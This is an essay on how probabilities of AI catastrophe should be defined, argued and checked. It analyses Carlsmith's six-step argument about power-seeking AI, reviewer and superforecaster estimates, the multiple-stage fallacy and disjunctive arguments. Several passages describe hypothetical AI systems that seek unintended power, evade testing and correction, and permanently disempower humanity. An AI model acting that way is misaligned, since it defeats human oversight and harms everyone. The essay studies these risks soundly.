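# How confident claims about catastrophic AI should be argued and checked

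## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for years about whether it could cause a disaster as large as human extinction, and many of them put a number on the chance. Insiders call this number "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Stated figures range from a fraction of one percent to 99.99%. Because nobody has observed such an event, each figure is a person's degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, and anyone using it has to find out exactly what that person believes and on what grounds.

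The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both firms of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals people intend, then publicly backed him. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in his TIME article *We Won't Know the Answers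 to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

Critics replied that the numbers were invented. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI and no data support the figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wondered what a sensible estimate would look like. Some people who give numbers concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, gives a probability of 10% to 20% but, as Scribner reports, also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling.

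The critics are right that nobody measured these probabilities, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Even Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs. He objects mostly to how the public understands them. Axios similarly observes that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while everyone else interprets it like the failure rate of an aircraft. Whether governments should act on such numbers is a separate question. Before anyone can debate that or check a number, the speaker has to specify the event, the deadline, the conditions, and whose belief the number represents.

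### The event, the deadline, the conditions and the believer

The meaning of a stated probability of AI catastrophe depends on which event it refers to. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and humanity can still recover. They reserve "existential" for outcomes from which humanity never recovers its full potential, which include extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, a consistent person's probability for existential catastrophe can't be lower than their probability for extinction, and it may be much higher. Somebody who expects AI systems to take control and leave most people alive could reasonably give 40% for existential catastrophe and 5% for extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers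 (2026) avoids this ambiguity near the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by defining "x-risk" as only extinction by AI.

The deadline attached to a probability can change when other people repeat it. Hubinger's 10% covers the decade ending in September 2036. Within a week, Shendruk described it as the chance that AI destroys us "by 2030", and soon afterwards an Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), used the same date in its headline. The most likely explanation is that Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", which sounds like Hubinger's phrase but refers to a date almost six years earlier. If the risk were constant over time, 10% over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Conversely, 10% by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full decade, so the retelling more than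 doubles the claim. Hubinger also considers the risk from existing models low, so he presumably places more of the danger in the later years, which would put his own figure for 2030 below 4.4%.

People add and drop conditions just as easily. Maxwell introduces Hubinger's figure as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in Hubinger's post. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, did state conditions. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens "most people could die". To turn this into an overall probability of catastrophe, readers would need to know how likely he thinks it is that someone will build superintelligence without that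 alignment. He has not given that number. According to *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), at a lecture in Toronto in November he declined to choose between 5%, 50% and 90% and said the danger was plausible enough to prepare for.

In his post, Hubinger wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI *could* kill all humans, but he used "I" for the probability, so citing it as Anthropic's estimate misquotes him. His figure was "more than" 10%, which is a lower bound. The headlines in Maxwell and The Irish Times both left out "more than".

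### What Dario Amodei said

The most widely repeated figure is the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington in September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he hates the term, and that he sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He gave no deadline and did not mention extinction. The two numbers add up to 100%, leaving no probability for a mediocre future, so he was probably drawing a rough line between good and bad outcomes rather than describing a defined event.

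Others have specified, in different ways, the event that Amodei left vague. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* has a headline about job losses and security risks, but later describes the 25% as the chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets the figure as covering a mixture of threats to societal systems, misuse and runaway outcomes. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%.

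His other statements only slightly clarify what he means. In an interview with Fortune (2023) he spoke of a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In June 2026 the interviewer in Bloomberg's film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) said he had given a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse". He did not dispute the description, attributed the risk to the number of countries and companies racing to build the technology, and agreed that 25% is too high. "Civilizational collapse" is the closest he comes to naming an event, and the phrase was the interviewer's. The safe way to cite him is therefore as giving a 25% chance that things go really badly, with no date.

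The table sets his figure beside five others. "Not stated" marks a gap in the claim as the source reports it.

| Whose belief | Figure | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Not stated; he thinks the next two to 10 years decide it | Not stated | Irving |
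| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Axios (2025) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated | Not stated | Axios (2026) |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Not stated | Maxwell |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | Scribner |

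Only Hubinger named a date. LeCun, the most dismissive of the six, gave the least precise estimate. He put the probability below his own probability of nuclear war over some unnamed period, and added that any guess is a wild one. Low estimates need the same four parts as high ones. The AI forecasting systems that Harford describes come closer to meeting this standard, giving a probability of less than 0.5% that AI will kill about a billion people by 2030.

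### Credence and conditional probability

Philosophers call the probability that a person gives to a claim their *credence*. If Hubinger's credence in extinction by 2036 were exactly 10%, he would think it as likely as blindly drawing a red ball from a bag of ten red balls and ninety white ones. This comparison makes the credence concrete even though a bet on extinction would be useless, since nobody could collect.

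People can state the same probability but hold it more or less firmly. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, and a few more tosses will not change that. Irving says that his 50% is not precise and that he means it to convey how many fundamental debates remain open. One good argument might reasonably move him to 20% or 80%. Anyone who states a probability should therefore also say what would change it.

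A *conditional probability*, written P(A|B), is the probability of A given that B is true. It equals the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of B. To illustrate Maxwell's condition "without proper safeguards" with invented numbers, suppose the overall chance of extinction is 10%, the chance of having proper safeguards is 50%, and the chance of extinction with them is 1%. Cases with safeguards contribute 0.5 × 1% = 0.5% to the overall chance. Cases without safeguards contribute the remaining 9.5%, so the chance of extinction *without* safeguards is 9.5% / 0.5 = 19%. Somebody who says 10% overall and somebody who says 19% without safeguards may therefore agree about everything. A reader who takes the 10% as the chance without safeguards, as that article did, roughly halves the speaker's estimate of that risk.

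### Odds, log-odds and small numbers

The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p/(1−p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. Suppose someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% sees evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 1:3, which is a probability of 25%.

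*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. In base 10, the same update is −0.954 + 0.477 = −0.477. Separate pieces of evidence can be added this way if they are independent, so two researchers who became alarmed after reading the same test results should not be counted twice.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
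| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | +4.00 |

Measured in odds, the gap between 1% and 0.01% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 1%, even though 1% and 0.01% both sound like "very unlikely" to most people. Going from 50% to 1% divides the odds by 99, and going from 1% to 0.01% divides them by 101. So a person who starts at 1% needs about as much evidence to justify 0.01% as an undecided person needs to justify 1%. Hubinger and Irving look far apart, but if they mean the same event and deadline, their odds differ by a factor of nine at most, far less than those of two skeptics at 1% and 0.01%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is exactly as far from even odds as 0.01% is, so it needs equally strong evidence.

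Plain probability remains the right scale for measuring what is at stake. Gowers reckons that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. (He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save about 800,000.) By the same calculation, a fall from 50% to 1% would save about four billion lives and a fall from 1% to 0.01% about 80 million, though the two take similar amounts of evidence to establish.

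### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. If she gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should occur. If 50 occur, a reader can treat her 10% as 25%. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out the problem with waiting to check a prediction that everyone will die, which is that no one would be left to check it if it came true.

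Survival would also be weak evidence against the forecasts of nearly everyone in this debate. Suppose humanity is fine in September 2036. A person who had said 10% gave that outcome a probability of 90%, and a person who had said 0.1% gave it 99.9%. Survival then favors the second person by a factor of only 1.11, which is hardly evidence at all. Against a forecast of 50%, the factor is about two. Survival would count heavily only against a forecast like Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and he has set no date. If a catastrophe did happen, the evidence would come too late to help. Forecasters' calibration on other questions is some guide, but nobody knows how well skill at predicting elections or benchmark scores carries over to an event with no precedent.

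Anyone who wants others to rely on a probability of AI catastrophe, whether 90% or one in a million, therefore has to support it long before the deadline. They have to state the event, date and conditions, and put their name to the claim. They also have to choose a form of argument, such as multiplying the probabilities of the steps a disaster would need, counting the routes to it, comparing past cases, defending a causal account or polling forecasters. Each form is prone to different errors, so the argument needs to be checked by someone who wants to find them. Finally, the claimant has to say which observations over the next year or two would raise or lower the probability, and by how much.

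## Multiplying the steps a catastrophe would need

One way to support a probability of catastrophe is to list everything that would have to happen first, give each step a probability, and multiply. Such an argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that the outcome needs all of the steps. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can name the step they would change, which is hard to do when given only a final figure such as 10% or 50%. But some critics think the method gives numbers that are too low on almost any subject, and call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

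Much of this dispute concerns an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He stated his claim more carefully than most people who give a p(doom). It covers only an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have.

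### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also *plan* in pursuit of objectives and have *strategic awareness*, meaning an accurate enough picture of what they would gain by holding power over people. In the table, each probability after the first is conditional on all the steps above it.

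| Step | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
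| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% from his own forecast of AI progress and invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives step 2 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs. Most of the other 20% is the chance that collections of narrow systems do those jobs well enough. He found step 3 the hardest. Controlling a system's objectives looks hard when developers select the system for its behavior and don't understand those objectives. But the system only has to behave well in situations it will actually meet, and developers can test, monitor and restrict it.

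He gives step 4 a 65% probability because, if dangerous systems look attractive, the least careful actors will probably use them and others will feel pressure to follow. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. Step 5 is a much bigger claim, since the trillion dollars of damage in step 4 is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than everyone permanently losing control. He admits he hasn't thought much about step 6.

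Carlsmith calls the 5% "highly-unstable" and gives a range of 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the steps. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that advanced AI destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits. That estimate has no deadline, so it isn't simply an update of the figure for 2070.

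### What shorter timelines change

The outlook for step 1 has changed most obviously since 2021. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a later median date, 2050, for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with top records in short-range forecasting tournaments), which defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. That isn't the same milestone as an APS system. Still, anyone who accepts the panel's date gives AGI at least even odds by 2050, and the odds would be higher by Carlsmith's deadline 20 years later.

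Shorter timelines alone can't explain Carlsmith's move above 10%. Raising step 1 to 95% would give a total of 7.5%, and even certainty about it would give only 7.9%, the product of his other five numbers. He must also have raised his probability for some later step, or added more for catastrophes that don't pass through all six steps.

But timelines can affect the later steps. One reason he didn't give alignment difficulty a higher probability was that 50 years is a long time to make progress. That reason mostly doesn't apply for someone who now expects APS systems within two or three years. If they put step 1 at 95% and raise step 3 from 40% to 60%, the product becomes 11.3%. The 60% is only an illustration, but anyone who changes the first step should then recheck the later ones.

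### Twelve reviewers and a gap of three million

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's draft and published twelve of them with the reviewers' permission. The reviewers included academic philosophers, AI safety researchers and a forecaster. Almost all of them gave probabilities for the same steps, so their estimates are unusually easy to compare.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
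|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
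| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | >77% |

Nate Soares merged some steps, giving 85% to feasibility, 95% to alignment being hard, and 95% to a catastrophe following from those two. He and Eli Lifland would both rather start from the ways humanity could survive. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 43.5%, but he gave 65% overall. The survey allowed the two figures to differ, and in his review he worried that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low.

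The highest total, Kokotajlo's, is more than three million times the lowest, David Thorstad's. But the two nearly agree about how fast AI will advance, with Thorstad giving 75% to feasibility and Kokotajlo giving 77%. Both give 98% to the last step.

Logarithms show where the gap does come from. Because each total is a product, the ratio between two totals is the product of the ratios at each step, and taking logs turns that into a sum:

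log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆)

P and Q are the two totals, and the lowercase letters are the step probabilities. The formula uses log probabilities rather than log-odds, which suit weighing evidence. Each step's share of the disagreement is its term divided by the sum.

| Step | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio | Log (base 10) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 77% | 75% | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
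| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.65 | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 750 | 2.88 | 46% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.48 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 190 | 2.28 | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about 82% of the gap between Thorstad and Kokotajlo. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's numbers for those two steps and kept the rest of his own, his total would rise from 0.00002% to 3.1%, which would put him beside Christian Tarsney near the middle of the table. A debate between Thorstad and Kokotajlo about when powerful AI will arrive would do little to resolve their disagreement.

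The shares should be read with some care because they depend on how Carlsmith divided the argument, and very small probabilities dominate them. If Thorstad had said 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, the gap would have shrunk by one unit on the log scale, yet many people would struggle to say which of those two figures they believe. A defense of his total therefore has to justify choosing 0.1% over 1%.

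### What the superforecasters changed

In a further exercise, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to review the same report. Carlsmith (2023) describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Their medians appear below beside Carlsmith's numbers from 2021.

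| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Log (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | +0.09 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | +0.05 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 | +0.16 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 | −0.42 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 | −0.90 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | −0.38 |

Superforecasters gave a lower total than Carlsmith because they expected people to stop dangerous systems, not because they doubted that such systems would exist. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on each of the first three steps, by a combined factor of two. They thought APS systems more likely, the incentives stronger and alignment harder. On the last three steps they were more optimistic by a combined factor of 49, and more than half of that (in logs) comes from the disempowerment step.

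The last step, whether permanent rule by AI systems would ruin humanity's future, differs from the others because it is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out. A good record of forecasting elections gives nobody special authority on it. Without that step, the products are 5.4% for Carlsmith and about 0.5% for the superforecasters, a factor of ten apart instead of 25.

Carlsmith updated only somewhat, because the written arguments hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to defer to raw numbers on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower figures than his. Evidence since then has raised some doubts about superforecasters' predictions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had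 underestimated it most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported a similar result for an earlier set of questions about AI benchmarks.

That record doesn't by itself undermine their total. They already gave the capability step a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and raising it to 100% would multiply their total by only 1.25. The record would matter much more if people who underestimate what AI systems can do also underestimate how hard those systems would be to stop. This is plausible, but forecasts of benchmark scores don't test it.

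### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers worried that the six-step form had pushed the answer down. The complaint goes back to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could cause human extinction. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

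By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. On Silver's numbers it should have been 25%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure in advance might not have been crazy. His criticism is of the conditional judgment that Trump, having already won four times, would still face a coin toss at each remaining stage. Putting 74% in place of Silver's last two stages and leaving the other four alone would have given 4.6%, about three times the original product. (The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, since the markets had seen how Trump won and not only that he did.)

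Yudkowsky then uses one name for several mistakes. A critic of an estimate needs to know which of these mistakes it contains, because they have different fixes.

One mistake is to multiply steps that the outcome doesn't need. The product is the probability that *all* the steps happen, and if the outcome can happen another way, its probability is higher. Carlsmith says his premises give a lower bound for this reason. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, deploy a dangerous system by accident, or lose control to systems that don't meet his definition. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He told a critic of the draft that he didn't see the main cases as making up more than about half of the risk, which would mean that including them at most roughly doubles the estimate.

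Another mistake is to ignore the earlier steps when judging the later ones. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, each of which has a 90% chance if the world is "hard" and a 10% chance if it is "easy". You don't know which world you live in, so you give each even odds. Each step, judged alone, then has a probability of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, and multiplying the four together gives 6.25%.

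The true answer is 32.8%, the average of the probability that all four steps happen in a hard world (0.9⁴ = 65.6%) and in an easy world (0.1⁴ = 0.01%). The naive answer is too low by a factor of five because it ignores that each step that happens makes a hard world more likely. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the world is hard rises from 50% to 90%, so the second step has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance, and after three steps the fourth has a 90% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and 90% also gives 32.8%.

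Even people who know this can update too little, because, as Yudkowsky notes, it is hard to update as much on an imagined event as you would if you saw it happen. Someone who gives a 40% probability to alignment being difficult has to imagine a world where it turned out to be difficult and developers were tempted to deploy the systems anyway, then ask how capable people in that world would be of stopping them.

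Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the later probabilities. Reaching step 4 could make step 5 less likely, because a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments. Carlsmith allowed for the chance that the world "gets its act together" at that point when he put disempowerment at 40%. A critic who says that an estimate ignores correlations should also say whether they would raise or lower it.

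Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle, and multiplying enough of these gives a product close to zero. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 90% and somebody describes it as 24 steps. The steps have to average about 99.6% each for the product to be 90%. Someone who gives each step 95%, which sounds confident, ends up with 29%. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to say 99.6%, and a motivated skeptic can always think of another step.

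All of this also applies to high estimates of catastrophe. Someone who assumes that humanity survives only if developers solve two dozen separate problems, each with some chance of failure, can conclude by the same arithmetic that doom is nearly certain.

### The case for multiplying anyway

The rule that Carlsmith uses to combine his numbers is a theorem of probability, the *chain rule*:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

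Multiplying conditional probabilities works for any number of steps, and the steps don't need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps happening. If the inputs are right, the product is exactly the probability that all the steps happen. So splitting a catastrophe into several stages isn't an error in itself. Yudkowsky recommends that people never reason this way, which goes further than his analysis supports.

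Yudkowsky had called the software engineer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote had explained, and that he saw no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had come out higher. He concedes that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes, and that in his first version the chance of failure for "other" reasons added up to an inflated 75%.

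Kaufman also asks for more examples, since two are too few to show that a method usually fails. He points out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. These points are reasonable, but businesses can check their rates against thousands of visitors, and nobody can check the steps to an AI takeover that way.

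Carlsmith warns that estimating a conclusion's probability directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many things have to go wrong. A vivid story of AI takeover may feel 30% likely to someone who has never noticed that it requires testing and every later attempt at correction to fail. To check whether using many premises had made his own estimate too low, he restated his argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well, and tried to make his probabilities agree across all the versions.

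Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's text, is more guarded, calling the fallacy "purported" and the problem "alleged". That caution seems about right, because a critic can't refute an estimate just by pointing out that it has many stages. The critic has to identify a step the outcome doesn't need, a conditional probability that would change if one really assumed the earlier steps had happened, or a middling probability that should be close to 0 or 1.

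### Two tests on the actual numbers

The superforecasters provide one check, because they also directly estimated the probability that all six steps are true. Their medians for the separate steps multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their direct estimates was 1%, five times as high. The survey had warned them about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether their own two figures differed. At first sight, the gap between the medians is what Yudkowsky would predict.

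The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products, even when every forecaster is consistent. The difference can be large. Nine of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave numbers for all six steps. The medians of their answers multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their overall figures is 3.5%. Here the product is almost three times too *high*, even though eight of the nine gave overall figures close to their own products. A proper test would compare each superforecaster's product with that person's direct answer.

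The other check is whether reviewers who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about the rest. They mostly are, since 13 of the 15 possible pairs among the six steps are positively correlated across reviewers on the log-odds scale. Thorstad's two tiny estimates could produce a correlation almost by themselves, but alignment difficulty and disempowerment still have a correlation of 0.68 among the nine other reviewers who answered both. With so few reviewers, the exact correlations are unreliable.

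This shows that people's expectations about different steps tend to go together. Some people expect technical problems to be hard to solve and institutions to be slow, and those expectations affect several steps at once, as the hard and easy worlds did in the example above. Each reviewer may still have conditioned perfectly given their own outlook.

Keeping each reviewer's numbers together matters to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. For the nine reviewers who gave six numbers, averaging the estimates for each step and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own numbers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. The second calculation is the right one for a reader who thinks each reviewer equally likely to be correct. The first halves the risk by mixing one reviewer's optimism with another's pessimism. This is the reviews' clearest demonstration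 of the conditioning error, and it comes from how the numbers are combined, whatever mistakes the reviewers made themselves.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

Froolow, a health economist, used the disagreement between people differently and reached a much more reassuring conclusion. In a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, Froolow argued that putting a single number on each step hides the most important fact about the risk. Froolow took the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity sees no alien civilizations. A formula may predict many civilizations on average and still leave a large chance of none, if some of its inputs could be tiny.

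Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline and added a separate question about humans deliberately using AI to cause extinction. Multiplying the survey's central estimates gave a risk of 18.7%. A computer simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The typical result was 1.6%. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

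The results are low because a low probability at one step shrinks the product, and a high probability at another step can't raise it again. If one step gets 10%, the product can be at most 10%, even if every other step gets 100%. A few very low answers can therefore pull down a large number of runs.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives great weight to small values, so it can be far below the chance that the catastrophe happens. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, that chance is the ordinary mean, about 15%, because half the time the risk is 30% and half the time it is almost zero. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2%, and insurance premiums based on it would be far too low to cover the losses. Froolow's ordinary mean stayed at around 15%, roughly where the foundation had put the risk, so the simulation describes how opinions spread out but gives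 no reason to lower the probability.

The sampling also separates answers that came from the same person. One run can combine an alarmed person's view of alignment with a relaxed person's view of disempowerment, even if no thoughtful person would hold both. Among Carlsmith's nine reviewers, this kind of mixing cuts the average from 11.2% to 5.6%. Because the runs are combinations of survey answers, the share of runs below 3% is the probability that the true risk is below 3% only if one assumes that the world is equally likely to match any of these combinations.

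Froolow's own checks also weaken the headline result. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, and in a separate run on adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, only 35% to 40% of the results fell below 3%. Froolow acknowledges that a different choice of steps could change the answer, and that a critic could use the method to produce arbitrarily low numbers by adding obscure steps, which is the multiple-stage fallacy.

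The analysis is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Froolow compared the runs below 3% with those above 35% to find which steps best distinguished them. Among the steps about loss of control, it was whether misaligned AI could grow powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone. That step also accounts for the largest part of the superforecasters' optimism and over a third of the gap between Kokotajlo and Thorstad. Better evidence about whether people could contain an AI system that had started to seek power would change more of these estimates than another forecast of when such systems will arrive.

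## Counting the routes to catastrophe and the routes to safety

Carlsmith's six steps make catastrophe look hard to reach, because all of them have to happen. Some people with much higher estimates think safety is the harder outcome to reach, because many different failures would each be enough to ruin humanity's future, and humanity has to avoid all of them. An argument is *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough for the outcome. Such arguments tend to produce high probabilities, and their errors mirror those people make when they multiply steps.

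### What has to go right

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the same theme, argued this way in 2022. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI "in our lifetimes" above 90%, excluding misuse. In reply to people who said he seemed to expect humanity to hit a small, unlikely target of disaster, he argued that survival is the small target and listed what it would require.

His list has sixteen entries in three groups. The first group concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use early AGI to stop anyone else from causing a disaster, a leading organization must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not interfere. The second concerns research. People have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The third concerns the organization that builds AGI first. Its staff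 have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, heed warning signs, stay together and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares gave no probabilities for the entries. If each had an independent 80% chance of going right, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%. At 95% each, it would be 44%. So two people could both call every entry "likely" while one puts the chance of doom at 97% and the other at 56%.

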